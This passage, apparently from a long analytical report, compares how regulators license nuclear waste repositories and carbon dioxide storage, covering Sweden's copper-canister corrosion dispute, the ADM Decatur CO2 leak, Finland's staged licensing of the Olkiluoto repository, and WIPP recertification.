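The critics' more serious claims were that hydrogen from the reaction enters the copper and makes it brittle and prone to cracking, and that salt builds up around the canister through a "sauna effect", in which heat from the waste evaporates incoming groundwater and the vapour escapes into the cooler tunnel above. In hot, salty, moist conditions they expected copper to corrode by 0.3 mm a year, or 50 mm in about 170 years. In the same set of reviews, Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf said that a cautious analysis would have 40% of the canisters collapsing within 100 years and the rest within 1,000.

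SKB answered that the vapour would condense in the clay close to the canister, so little salt could build up. It relied mainly on two tests lasting 21 and 90 days, in which the clay took up moisture from the air. Szakálos and Leygraf objected that water in the repository would be salty, liquid and under high pressure, and that the copper was badly corroded after a week in the one test with salt water. This criticism of the experiments is fair, but it does not show that corrosion of 0.3 mm a year would continue for centuries in a sealed repository. Scully and Hicks found SKB's conclusion reasonable, though they wanted a better explanation of why salt had built up near a heater in a long field experiment in Switzerland.

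King and colleagues, who work or consult for waste organizations in Canada and Switzerland, call the oxygen-free reaction a "laboratory curiosity" that used considerable resources. They are less dismissive of other outside suggestions and think it is relevant to study how copper behaves while the clay is still partly dry.

### Twenty years underground

Between 1996 and 1999, SKB had installed seven test packages about 450 metres down in its Äspö laboratory in southern Sweden. Each had a copper pipe 4.7 metres long, with a heater inside and rings of bentonite around it. In autumn 2019, after 20 years, SKB retrieved two of the packages. One had been heated to 90°C and the other to at least 120°C.

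Johansson, Svensson and colleagues (2020), in *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests*, used the amount of copper in the surrounding clay to estimate how much the pipes had corroded. The cooler pipe had lost 0.2 to 4.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), depending on the place, and the hotter one 0.2 to 13.8.

If the worst-affected copper corroded steadily for 20 years, it lost about 690 nm a year, and 50 mm of copper would last about 72,000 years. (The similarity to the rate for eroded clay is a coincidence.) But if trapped oxygen caused the corrosion and then ran out, the loss from that cause would still be about 14 micrometres after 100,000 years. The measured depth is compatible with both explanations.

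SKB believed that most of the corrosion happened early. A package it had retrieved after six years at similar temperatures had lost up to 9.6 micrometres. At a steady rate, the loss would have reached about 31 micrometres after 20 years, more than twice what SKB found. SKB also estimated that the packages had trapped enough oxygen to corrode the whole pipe by an average of 13.2 micrometres.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. If the 6-year and 20-year packages were otherwise identical, the difference of 4.2 micrometres would mean that corrosion continued at about 300 nm a year after the sixth year. SKB suggested that dissolved copper left over from the early reaction with oxygen had continued to attack the metal, or that the packages had trapped different amounts of oxygen.

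In *The most important comments to the SKB LOT report TR-20-14* (2020), Szakálos and Leygraf called the corrosion rate without oxygen "catastrophic" for SKB's design. The disagreement depends on when the oxygen ran out. MKG, a Swedish environmental group that scrutinizes nuclear waste plans, also raised this question with the regulator. The hottest parts of the copper pipes had corroded most, and SKB switched on the heaters about four months after installation. If microbes had used up the oxygen by then, something other than oxygen must have corroded the hot copper.

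Nobody had measured when the oxygen disappeared. SKB had designed the experiment to study clay, and in the 1990s few instruments could have measured this in tightly packed bentonite. SKB also had not examined the copper surfaces beforehand, so small pits were hard to distinguish from machining marks.

SSM commissioned an independent review, Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021), *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's* experiment. The reviewers could not be certain that most of the corrosion happened while oxygen was present, but they found no evidence that SKB's interpretation was wrong. The critics replied in Szakálos and Leygraf (2021), *Comments to the LOT QA report*, that air inside the pipe would have drawn hydrogen out of the copper. If so, the experiment is not evidence for or against hydrogen damage.

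The two sides disagreed about when the oxygen ran out, so a record of that time would have been more useful than several more years of exposure, which might not have settled the dispute.

### The court and the regulator disagree

On 23 January 2018, the government received different recommendations from SSM and the Land and Environment Court. SSM endorsed SKB's application (*Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*). The court said the repository was permissible only if SKB documented that it would be safe in the long term despite uncertainty about the canister (Land and Environment Court, 2018). It listed five problems: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting caused by sulphide, cracking caused by sulphide, embrittlement by hydrogen, and the effect of radiation on the last three. *Diverging recommendations on Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository* (International Panel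 on Fissile Materials, 2018) quotes the court as saying there was "still uncertainty" about whether the canister could contain the waste in the long term.

The two bodies applied different laws. Under the nuclear law, SSM licenses a repository in steps, so it could approve this step and require more evidence before the next. According to SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister*, the environmental law required the court to answer yes or no based on the documents in front of it. MKG reports that the court accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable, but considered the possible canister problems serious enough to put compliance with SSM's limits in doubt. The court could therefore refuse to rely on evidence SKB had only promised, without concluding that the critics were right about the chemistry.

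SKB submitted more evidence, and in September 2019 SSM told the government that the evidence was satisfactory. SSM also accepted SKB's interpretation of the 20-year experiment, partly because the corrosion products were ones that form when oxygen is present. The government approved the repository in January 2022. Finland had already licensed construction of a repository with the same kind of canister. The Swedish court later granted the environmental permit (GPS Daily, *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*).

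### What if the canisters fail anyway?

SSM relied on what-if analysis as well as its own view of the chemistry. What-if analysis means assuming that a disputed failure happens, without judging its probability, and calculating the harm. In the most extreme case for the canisters, all 6,000 have already failed when the repository closes, and only the clay and rock hold back the waste. SKB and SSM's consultants each calculated a peak dose of about 1 mSv a year to the most exposed group in this case.

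That is about as much as people receive from background radiation, and it equals the American limit for Yucca Mountain after 10,000 years. But Sweden's risk limit of one in a million corresponds to only about 0.014 mSv a year. (SSM's staff use a slightly higher figure, about 0.016 mSv.) A dose of 1 mSv is about 70 times the limit and gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. If every canister failed, the repository would therefore do limited harm to any one person but would clearly break the rules.

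The result also shows how sure the regulator needs to be about the canisters. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the critics are right and all the canisters fail early, and that the dose is negligible otherwise. The expected dose is then *q* × 1 mSv, which is below the limit if *q* is less than about 1.4%. An assessor can therefore accept the repository if they give the critics a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but not if they give them a 1 in 20 chance. Judging whether *q* is below 1.4% is much easier than judging whether the probability of early failure is below one in a million.

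However, the calculation assumes that the clay still works. Szakálos and Leygraf argued that salt would turn the clay into a brittle, cracked mass, so the dose could exceed 1 mSv if they were right about both the copper and the clay. Removing only the canisters accounts for the disputed claim about copper, but not for the claim that the same process would also destroy the clay.

SSM's staff also did a rougher what-if analysis for each proposed way the canisters could fail. They stressed that the results were order-of-magnitude estimates. The table gives how many canisters fail within 100,000 years and the highest yearly dose.

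| Assumed problem | Canisters failed | Highest dose (mSv a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion by oxygen-free water | 0 | 0 |
| Pitting | 25 | 0.0007 |
| Cracking caused by sulphide | 28 | 0.013 |
| Hydrogen damage in faulty welds | 28 | 0.013 |
| Copper that cracks when it deforms slowly | 2,385 | 0.35 |

The most famous problem did the least harm, and only the last problem clearly exceeded the limit. As the clay swells, it presses the copper shell inwards, closing a gap of up to a few millimetres between the shell and the iron insert. SKB requires copper that can stretch by at least 15% without cracking. The staff assumed that it might stretch by only 1% if the clay took thousands of years to swell, as it could in the driest holes. No laboratory can deform copper that slowly, so how far it can stretch has to be predicted from a theory of how the metal behaves, and some experiments had cast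 doubt on SKB's theory.

Corrosion threatens mainly the few canisters that sulphide can easily reach, while slow deformation would affect a large share of all the canisters. The what-if analysis therefore pointed to a possible problem that was not on the court's list, but it cannot show whether the problem is real. The estimates for cracking and hydrogen damage are too rough and too close to the limit to count as a pass.

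### Whether a model can be validated

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (*Science*, 1994) that even passing every check cannot validate a model. They wrote that a model can be proved true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where everything relevant is known. Natural systems are open. A geologist measures rock in a few boreholes and has to infer the rest, and conditions outside the model can change.

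A correct prediction does not show that a model is true, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out. In the Äspö experiment, for example, early corrosion and steady corrosion could both produce a loss of 13.8 micrometres. A wrong prediction is also hard to interpret, since the fault may lie in the theory, the input data or the measurement. A model that has matched the past can still fail if the system later changes. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that successful predictions can support a model, but said this support is always partial. They objected to the word "validated" because it suggests to the public that a model is true.

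The usual reply is that a decision requires only a model with enough support for the purpose, not a true one. Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued in 1992 that groundwater models cannot be validated, and Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues answered that they would be satisfied with engineering confidence instead of certainty. Similarly, King and colleagues agree that models of container lifetime are difficult or impossible to validate, but say the purpose is to predict a minimum lifetime, not the exact one.

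A minimum lifetime is much easier to support. For a shell to last 100,000 years, the copper must lose less than 500 nm a year on average. If the calculated rate with intact clay is 5 nm a year, that figure could be almost 100 times too low and the conclusion would still hold. A canister that loses 700 nm a year in eroded clay has no such margin, so whether it lasts 100,000 years depends on when the erosion begins.

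Both arguments are sound, because Oreskes and her colleagues asked whether anyone can show that a model is true, while their critics asked whether it is good enough to act on. But a hundredfold margin is no help if the model leaves out a process that destroys copper a thousand times faster. Anyone who calls a model adequate should therefore say which decision it is adequate for, how large an error that decision could tolerate, and what evidence makes a larger error unlikely.

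## Permitting carbon dioxide storage through limits, monitoring and liability

In the United States, a company that wants to store carbon dioxide underground needs a Class VI permit under EPA's rules for injection wells. The company must stay within fixed limits, keep measuring, repair what goes wrong and guarantee the money for repairs. It does not have to calculate the chance that the gas will escape over the next 10,000 years. This approach is workable because, unlike at a repository, early measurements can reveal a wrong forecast.

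### What the permit requires

EPA wrote the Class VI rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act, so their purpose is to protect underground sources of drinking water, including ones that nobody uses yet. The rules set no minimum share of the injected carbon dioxide that must stay underground.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria and Standards Applicable to Class VI Wells* (2010), an applicant must first show that the geology is suitable. The porous rock must be large enough to hold all the carbon dioxide, and the caprock must have no faults or cracks that let fluid through. The regulator may also ask about other tight layers higher up.

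The applicant then models how far the gas and the raised pressure will spread. The pressure can push salty water up an open well that the gas never reaches. The region where either could endanger drinking water is the "area of review". The model must run until the gas stops moving, the pressure can no longer drive fluid into drinking water, or a period chosen by the regulator ends. At least every five years, the operator must check the model against new measurements and redraw the area if necessary.

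Within that area, the operator must find every old well and mine that may go through the caprock, and repair any that could let fluid up. The operator can only repair wells it knows about, and people can still dispute the risk from a known one. Ramirez-Franco (2026) reports in *Residents say Illinois has a literal hole in a plan* that residents of central Illinois are objecting to an ethanol producer's plan to store 90 million tons of carbon dioxide because an abandoned oil well could let the gas escape.

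The injection well needs steel and cement that can withstand the fluids they will touch. The injection pressure must stay below 90% of the pressure that would fracture the rock receiving the gas. Instruments record the pressure continuously. The operator checks samples of the well's materials for corrosion every three months and tests for leaks along the outside of the well every year. The operator also samples the groundwater above the caprock and tracks the gas as it spreads. If the well may be leaking, the operator must stop injecting and tell the regulator within 24 hours.

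The operator also needs an emergency plan and a financial guarantee, such as a trust fund, a bond or an insurance policy. A financially strong company may rely on its own assets. The guarantee has to cover what the regulator would pay an outside contractor to repair old wells, plug the injection well, respond to emergencies and care for the site after injection.

After injection ends, the operator must keep monitoring for 50 years by default. The regulator can approve a shorter period if the operator shows that drinking water will no longer be in danger, and must extend the period if the operator cannot show this by the end of it. The operator's duty of care ends once the regulator agrees to close the site.

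### Estimates of how much gas stays down

Scientists have made the long-term estimates that the permit does not require. In its 2005 *Special Report on Carbon Dioxide Capture and Storage*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it "very likely" (a probability of 90 to 99%) that well-chosen and well-managed sites would keep more than 99% of the gas for 100 years, and "likely" (66 to 90%) that they would do so for 1,000 years. The panel based these judgments on models and on comparable natural and engineered sites.

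Keeping 99% of the carbon dioxide underground for 1,000 years means losing an average of 0.001% a year. At that rate, about 90% would be left after 10,000 years, which is how long *Carbon Capture Is Booming* (Hofmann, 2026) says the carbon needs to stay buried.

Juan Alcalde and colleagues modelled the whole 10,000 years in *Estimating geological CO2 storage security to deliver on climate mitigation* (2018). For well-regulated storage in regions with a moderate density of wells, they found a 50% chance that leakage to the air would stay below 0.0008% a year, with more than 98% of the gas still underground at the end. A steady leak of 0.0008% a year would release about 8% over that time, so keeping more than 98% underground requires leakage to stay well below that rate for most of the period. Leakage can fall that low in the model because gas that dissolves or gets stuck in small pores can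 no longer rise.

Their estimate of the share retained fell to 78% with poor regulation. They called this case unrealistic, but the rise in loss from about 2% to about 22% shows how much the main estimate depends on good regulation. The panel's estimate has a similar condition in the words "well-managed". Neither estimate gives the probability that a particular site will leak, which depends on that site's wells, rock and operators.

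### Probabilities that set a sum of money

Some permit applications use probabilities to work out how much money the operator should guarantee. Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an agricultural company, captures carbon dioxide from its ethanol plant in Decatur, Illinois, and has injected it nearby since 2011. In 2022 and 2023 it applied for permits for more wells.

Its consultants began with a published database of more than 140 features, events and processes, the same kind of list that repository assessors use. They compared it with other sources, including a 2007 risk assessment for another storage project, FutureGen, and ended up with 13 events that could cost money. Each event has a range of yearly probabilities and a range of costs. For each year, a computer program draws a probability from the event's range, determines at random whether the event happens and, if it does, draws a cost. The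 program repeats the whole history many times with different random draws, a method called Monte Carlo. ADM's version used 100,000 histories, each covering 15 years of injection and the following 10 years.

The average cost of emergencies was $5.34 million in ADM's *CCS3 Application* (2022) and $4.47 million in ADM's *CCS#5,6,7 Application* (2023). Adding plugging, monitoring and site closure brought the guarantees to $14.3 million and $13.2 million. The probabilities are blacked out in the main text of both public copies, but an April 2022 appendix to the second application gives a full set. The table shows some of them.

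| Event | Yearly probability per item | Items | Most likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline rupture | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 170 | 3 | $515,000 |
| Fast leak through one of the project's own wells | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 9 | $1.25 million |
| Fast leak through a known deep well | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1.22 million |
| Fast leak through an unrecorded deep well | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $2.12 million |
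| Slow leak through the caprock | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 1 | $0.8 million |
| Fast leak through the caprock | 1 to 3 in 10 billion | 1 | $7.94 million |

The appendix's text gives the last probability as 3 in 100 million, a hundred times the highest value in its table, apparently because someone read a percentage as a fraction. The mistake hardly affects the cost, because the event adds almost nothing to the total at either probability. But no operating record could have exposed it, since both probabilities are too low for a leak to be expected in any observable time.

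The 100 known deep wells have far more influence on the expected cost. At the midpoints of the published ranges, fast and slow leaks through them account for about 93% of it, though this share is approximate because the midpoints give a total of about $7 million, somewhat more than ADM reported. Yet ADM budgeted nothing in the same application for repairing old wells, because it found no known well in the area deep enough to matter. If that is right, the expected cost of emergencies is only about $500,000, and the guarantee is larger than necessary and does not reflect the risks of this site.

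The expected cost also depends on how the program draws probabilities from a range. An even draw between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 gives an average of about 1 in 2,000, because about 90% of the draws are above 1 in 10,000. If the consultants had treated each tenfold step as equally likely, the average would have been about 1 in 7,000 and the expected cost would have fallen by roughly two-thirds.

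ADM's consultants recommended the average as a practical balance between cost and likelihood. An insurer with hundreds of similar sites could reasonably set aside the average for each one. But a guarantee for a single site matters most when something has gone badly wrong and the operator cannot pay. In ADM's table, one fast leak through an old well could cost up to $12.2 million, more than twice the average for all emergencies combined.

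A higher probability of a leak at Decatur would only have required ADM to guarantee more money, whereas a higher probability of a dike at Yucca Mountain could have made the repository exceed its dose limit.

### The leak at Decatur

ADM's second injection well, CCS#2, operates under a Class VI permit that took effect in 2017. ADM planned to inject 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for five years, according to EPA (2016). The gas goes into the Mount Simon sandstone, about 1,700 to 2,150 metres down. The sandstone lies beneath the caprock, the Eau Claire formation, which lies beneath another porous layer, the Ironton-Galesville. The St. Peter formation, the deepest layer that the law protects as a source of drinking water, is higher still.

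The permit required two deep monitoring wells. Each went through the caprock so that ADM could sample the Mount Simon, where the carbon dioxide was stored, and the Ironton-Galesville above the caprock. In the second monitoring well, salty water saturated with carbon dioxide corroded holes in the steel tubing. Fluid entered the tubing in the Mount Simon, rose through the caprock inside the well, and flowed into the Ironton-Galesville through openings ADM had made for sampling.

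ADM's *Description of Required Actions Identified and Completed for VW#1 and VW#2* (2025) estimates that 2,670 to 3,940 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3,000 to 6,200 cubic metres of brine escaped this way between January 2022 and 3 November 2023. The carbon dioxide amounts to about one day's injection at the planned rate, and less than 0.1% of the 4.5 million tons ADM had stored at Decatur. Adams (2024) reported an earlier figure of 8,000 tonnes in *ADM carbon sequestration project violated Safe Drinking Water Act, per EPA*, but that figure included both the carbon dioxide and the brine.

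ADM did not know about the leak while it was happening. The well's instruments had failed, and after trying to restore them, the company began pulling out the tubing in October 2023. According to Agriculture Dive, it found so much corrosion that it could not recover all of the tubing, so it plugged the well. The plugs apparently stopped the leak. In March 2024, about four months later, ADM sampled above the caprock and found fluid from the storage layer.

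ADM told EPA about the leak in its regular half-yearly report, which the agency received on 31 July 2024. A company spokesperson said this followed the permit's reporting rules for events that do not endanger drinking water. The rules require a report within 24 hours if there is evidence that the gas may endanger drinking water, so when EPA learned of the leak depended partly on ADM's judgement that it did not.

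EPA issued a notice of violation on 14 August 2024, but the public learned of the leak only in September, when POLITICO reported it (Snider, 2024, *EPA proposes enforcement order over ADM’s CO2 leak*). On 19 September, EPA published a proposed order and said it had seen no sign of a threat to drinking water (EPA, 2024, *ADM Geologic Sequestration Well*). It still advised local water systems to monitor taste and odour.

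EPA's *Administrative Order on Consent* (2024) alleges two violations: ADM let fluid move into a layer where the fluid was not permitted, and it failed to do the required monitoring at the broken well. ADM accepted the order's conditions without admitting or denying the factual allegations.

While the second monitoring well was out of service, ADM relied on the first one to detect leaks. In October 2024, ADM reported that this well had leaked too. Its sliding valves had probably not sealed properly, and up to 43 cubic metres of brine had crossed the caprock. ADM stopped injecting carbon dioxide.

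EPA finalized the order on 13 August 2025. ADM told reporters that EPA had cleared it to resume injection and that it would restart in the coming days (Anchondo, 2025, *EPA finalizes order on carbon leak as ADM plans to restart injections*). By May 2026, ADM was in the third phase of a monitoring plan whose second phase begins when injection restarts, which suggests that injection had resumed.

ADM replaced the corroded steel with a more resistant alloy and rebuilt both wells so that each reaches only one of the two layers. It left the escaped fluid where it was. Pumping it out would have taken about three years, recovered only half of the carbon dioxide, and released almost all of that into the air. In its latest status report, ADM (2026) describes building the pad for two more monitoring wells and says EPA was still reviewing changes to the company's permits.

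### Whether the safeguards worked

EPA and ADM can cite the outcome in their defence. When EPA (2025) announced the final order, it said the leak had not put public health at risk because almost a mile of rock, including two impermeable layers, separated the fluid from local drinking water. Only a tiny share of the gas escaped, and none reached the surface. Sampling eventually revealed the leak, ADM reported it, and EPA made ADM repair the wells and improve the monitoring. ADM's modelling predicts that the fluid will hardly move over the next 100 years.

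Two members of Congress, Sean Casten and Jared Huffman, drew the opposite conclusion in a letter to EPA published by Rep. Casten's office (2025). They objected that monitoring equipment had been failing since 2020, that EPA had not told the public about the leak, and that the final order imposed no penalty and left the rules unchanged. EPA had warned other permit applicants in June 2024 that a commonly used steel was prone to corrosion, three months before the public heard about Decatur. The two members asked EPA to halt all injection and stop approving new wells until it could show that existing wells were not leaking.

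The evidence supports EPA's view of the harm and its critics' view of the monitoring. The monitoring system was meant to catch leaks early but missed this one for 22 months. ADM plugged the well because the well's instruments were broken, without knowing that it was leaking. If the instruments had been working while the tubing corroded, the leak might have continued for longer. The monitoring wells also caused the leaks, since they were the only known route through the caprock. Every deep monitoring well carries this risk, which ADM's new design reduces by no longer connecting the two layers inside one well.

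The rock above the leak did the most to prevent harm, but the permit had not identified any confining layer between the Ironton-Galesville and the St. Peter. EPA's reassurance about two impermeable layers may well be correct, but it refers to the shallow water that local people use, and the protected St. Peter lies much closer to the leak. The order made ADM study the rock between the leak and the St. Peter, which a regulator could have required before injection began.

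The leak is also a check on ADM's probabilities. The consultants dated their appendix 6 April 2022, about three months after the leak began by ADM's later estimate. In it, they put the chance of a leak through any of the project's nine wells in 25 years at no more than about 1 in 220. By October 2024, two of the four deep wells at the site had leaked. These four had been in the ground for a combined 50 years or so, so the observed rate was about one leak per 25 well-years. The highest rate in the appendix, counting fast and slow leaks together, was one per 50,000 well-years. Two leaks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but chance is a poor explanation for a roughly two-thousandfold difference.

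Part of the reason may be that the probabilities mirrored the FutureGen assessment and did not reflect the condition of ADM's own equipment. The required corrosion tests could also have missed the problem, because the rules let an operator test metal samples in the injected carbon dioxide stream, whereas the tubing at Decatur corroded in brine saturated with carbon dioxide.

### More wells and more regulators

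Adams described Decatur as the only project of its kind in the country in 2024, but many companies now want to build similar ones. According to Hofmann, EPA had approved 19 Class VI permits by September 2026 and was reviewing 142 more applications, a third of them less than a year old. State regulators had dozens more applications.

EPA can make a state responsible for these permits. It gave Texas this authority from 15 December 2025 (EPA, 2025). Texas was the sixth state to receive it, after North Dakota, Wyoming, Louisiana, West Virginia and Arizona, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). More states were seeking it in 2026, and the federal government was encouraging them.

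The transfer matters more for carbon storage than it would for a repository. A repository's licence depends heavily on a calculation that outside experts can examine for years before the decision, whereas a storage permit depends on what inspectors do after it is issued, such as noticing that a monitoring well has produced no data for months. If a state approves permits faster than it hires inspectors, protection weakens even though the written rules stay the same.

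The federal rules date from 2010. The version in force in August 2026 still had the 50-year default and the same general requirement that a well's materials suit the fluids they touch. Regulators therefore have to apply the specific lessons of Decatur, such as using better steel and keeping the two layers separate, through individual permits.

### After the monitoring ends

Early detection can be trusted at a storage site mainly because the danger should decline. ADM's consultants explain that the pressure is highest when injection stops and then falls. Over time, more of the gas also dissolves or gets trapped in the rock. The calculated dose from the Yucca Mountain repository, by contrast, was still rising after a million years. Fifty years of monitoring can therefore cover the most dangerous period at a storage site, but would miss almost everything that could go wrong at a repository.

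Some leaks, however, could develop slowly. Cement plugs and steel in old wells may decay over centuries while some of the gas can still rise, and, as with a slowly corroding canister, 50 years without a leak are little evidence against that. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who sees such a record should put the chance of another 1,000 leak-free years at only about 5%. Anyone more confident than that has to rely on the physics that makes leaks less likely over time.

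The operator therefore needs a long-term forecast again when it wants to stop monitoring. For a monitoring period shorter than 50 years, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-injection site care and site closure* requires predictions of how fast the pressure will fall, when the gas will stop moving and how much of it the rock will trap. The operator must also assess the plugs in abandoned wells, use reasonably cautious values and test which uncertainties matter most. This resembles a small performance assessment, but it has no numerical limit and no fixed number of years to cover, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about when a site no longer endangers drinking water.

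No operator has completed the default 50 years of monitoring, since a site that began under the 2010 rules cannot do so before 2060. ADM budgeted for ten years of monitoring.

Once the regulator approves closure, the operator plugs the monitoring wells and no longer has to maintain the financial guarantee. A permanent note on the property deed records the carbon dioxide below, and the authorities that control drilling receive notice so that they can set conditions on new wells. The deed note and the notice may prevent someone from drilling into the gas by accident, but they do not detect leaks or pay for repairs.

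Some states fill part of this gap. Under North Dakota's storage law, the state can take over the stored gas and the responsibility for it no sooner than ten years after injection ends, and operators pay fees into a fund for long-term monitoring. This gives future residents somebody to turn to, but taxpayers bear the risk that the fund is too small. The handover also weakens the operator's reason to spend money now on preventing leaks that would appear only afterward.

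Repository regulators could not leave such a gap, because they assume that nobody will be watching. A storage regulator could similarly ask permit applicants how much carbon dioxide would escape if a well began to leak a century after closure and nobody noticed. Applicants would not have to estimate any probabilities to answer. The Decatur well lost between 1,450 and 2,140 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 1,000 years at that rate, a single well would release between a third and a half of the 4.5 million tons stored there. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because the pressure would fall and the rock would trap some of the gas, but the operator would have to show how much smaller.

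## Licensing in stages and revising the claim

Once a repository is full and sealed, getting the waste out again would be slow, dangerous and expensive. Regulators therefore usually decide separately on the site, construction, operation and closure, and the developer uses each step to collect evidence for the next. Developers can compare sites using boreholes drilled from the surface, but they need tunnels to see what the rock is like at the planned depth. Workers can then practise installing canisters without fuel in the tunnels before anyone has to decide whether to bury real fuel.

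Finland has taken this process further for spent fuel than any other country. Its repository is about 430 metres down at Olkiluoto, on the west coast, and uses the same design as Sweden's. Its developer, Posiva, is owned by the power companies TVO and Fortum.

| Step | Date | What it allowed | What it left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | 2000, ratified 2001 | Digging an underground research facility | Whether the rock is suitable |
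| Construction licence | November 2015 | Building the repository | Whether the parts can be installed as planned |
| Operating licence | October 2026 | Disposal, after a final inspection | An updated safety case within ten years |
| Closure | 2120s | Sealing the repository | Responsibility passes to the state |

### Permission to build

Posiva applied for the construction licence at the end of 2012. Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) concluded that the repository "can be constructed to be safe" and that doses after closure would stay below the limits "with high probability". But STUK (2015) listed what Posiva still had to prove. Before excavating the tunnels for the canisters, Posiva had to show that it could install the canisters and clay accurately enough. While building the first of those tunnels, it had to show that its method for choosing suitable rock was reliable.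 It also had to make the safety case clearer, more traceable and more reliable before applying to operate the repository.

The government granted the licence on 12 November 2015, for up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium. According to the official announcement, reposted by Kearney (2015), Posiva also had to analyse whether it could retrieve the fuel. SBS's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan* gave 2023 as the likely start of operation.

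STUK approved construction partly on the promise of later evidence, which the Swedish court refused to do for the same design. The risk to people is small at this step because the tunnel holds no fuel yet. If the tests had failed, Posiva would have lost money and time. Relying on promised evidence is harder to justify once fuel is underground.

### A review that overran

On 30 December 2021, Posiva applied for a licence to operate from March 2024 to the end of 2070. STUK began its review in May 2022, and the ministry in charge wanted an answer by the end of 2023. It extended the deadline three times, to the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and finally June 2026.

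When the review was first delayed, STUK's project manager said there was "no question of any dramatic delay", according to World Nuclear News' *Completion of Finnish repository review delayed*. The application was large, and STUK had told Posiva to update parts of it. World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed* reports that by the second extension, Posiva had still not completed the necessary documents and had changed some of its technical plans.

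In January 2025, STUK also warned in its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025) that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to press ahead before it had fully taken the requirements into account. STUK had begun supervising Posiva's organization more closely the previous autumn. Later in 2025, STUK was still waiting for most of the test reports on equipment important to safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*.

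At the time of the third extension, STUK had found uncertainties in the safety case and still needed to know how they affected long-term safety. Posiva had also replaced the clay it originally planned to use with another material, and had not finished demonstrating how well the new one works (World Nuclear News, *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*). Since the clay protects the copper from sulphide, evidence from the old clay supports the new design only if the two materials behave alike.

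Posiva said in its annual report for 2025 that the review had gone "fairly well" apart from small delays. Some of the trouble was paperwork, but STUK could not have judged the repository properly by the original deadline because some of the design and much of the evidence changed afterwards.

### The licence and what came after it

On 4 August 2026, STUK announced that the repository met the legal safety requirements. It proposed that Posiva carry out its first periodic safety assessment earlier than planned, update the long-term safety case and fill gaps in some plans. In World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), the project manager said that the first operating experience must be used to improve safety.

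The government granted the operating licence on 22 October, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository (Posiva, *Historiallinen päätös*, 2026). The licence runs to the end of 2070 and keeps the limit of 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which would fill about 3,300 canisters. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that the licence covers fuel from only four reactors, so Posiva would need further permission to bury fuel from Finland's newest reactor, Olkiluoto 3.

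Posiva must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year. It could bury no more than about 600 by the ten-year deadline, less than a fifth of the total. If the update reveals a serious problem, most of the fuel will still be above ground.

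Even with the licence, Posiva could not start disposal until it had finished its commissioning tests and STUK had inspected the facility and confirmed in a separate decision that it met every requirement for starting, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* explains. Posiva had hoped to be ready by the end of 2026 but gave no starting date when it received the licence.

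No spent fuel was underground at the end of November. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) said disposal would start in the first half of 2027, but named no source. Posiva had drilled the first hole for a real canister in August, two months before it received the licence (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*, 2026).

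### Recertifying a repository already in use

In 1998, EPA certified that WIPP, the American repository for weapons waste, met the limits on releases over 10,000 years. WIPP received its first waste in 1999. Congress required EPA to recertify it periodically until it closes, and each time DOE submits a new performance assessment based on up-to-date information. EPA recertified WIPP in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022, according to its *WIPP Certification and Recertification*.

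DOE originally had to apply every five years, but the last two reviews each took more than three years, leaving less than two before the next application was due. In 2023 EPA agreed to count the five years from the date it declares an application complete, which moved the next deadline from March 2024 to 26 November 2026. EPA argued that this would give DOE more time for experiments and for improving the assessment. But an error in the 2019 application could also go uncorrected for longer.

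EPA considers changes to the repository separately from recertification. In March 2024, DOE asked to add two panels, which are areas of underground rooms, to the ten in the original design. It had lost space mainly because a 2014 accident contaminated part of the repository.

DOE supported the request with an assessment of a 19-panel repository, the size it expects WIPP to reach. EPA could not judge two panels from a calculation for 19, so it demanded a separate calculation for 12, though EPA (2025) concedes that its instructions may have been unclear. DOE delivered the new calculation in February 2025, and EPA approved the two panels on 31 July.

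The most obvious change to the inputs was the number of panels. Because the rules assume that people will drill at random places, a larger waste area means more hits. If the area grows by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.12 square kilometres, the expected number of hits rises from 3 to 3.6, at 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. If each hit has a 1% chance of releasing more than the set amount, the chance of exceeding that amount rises from about 3.0% to 3.5%, still well below the 10% limit.

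These figures are invented, and the new panels mostly replace space that DOE could not use. In the real case, DOE's calculation showed only a limited change in releases from the 2019 assessment, and the mean stayed below EPA's limits. EPA's sensitivity study confirmed this.

DOE did not change another important input, the probability that a driller will hit a pocket of pressurized brine under the waste. The brine could carry radioactive material to the surface. DOE relied on a 1987 survey that also covered the area of the new panels, and EPA agreed that no new survey was necessary. The survey's age matters little because brine pockets are unlikely to have moved in 40 years. Evidence that the survey could not detect them reliably would be a better reason for doubt.

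### What a reviewer can add

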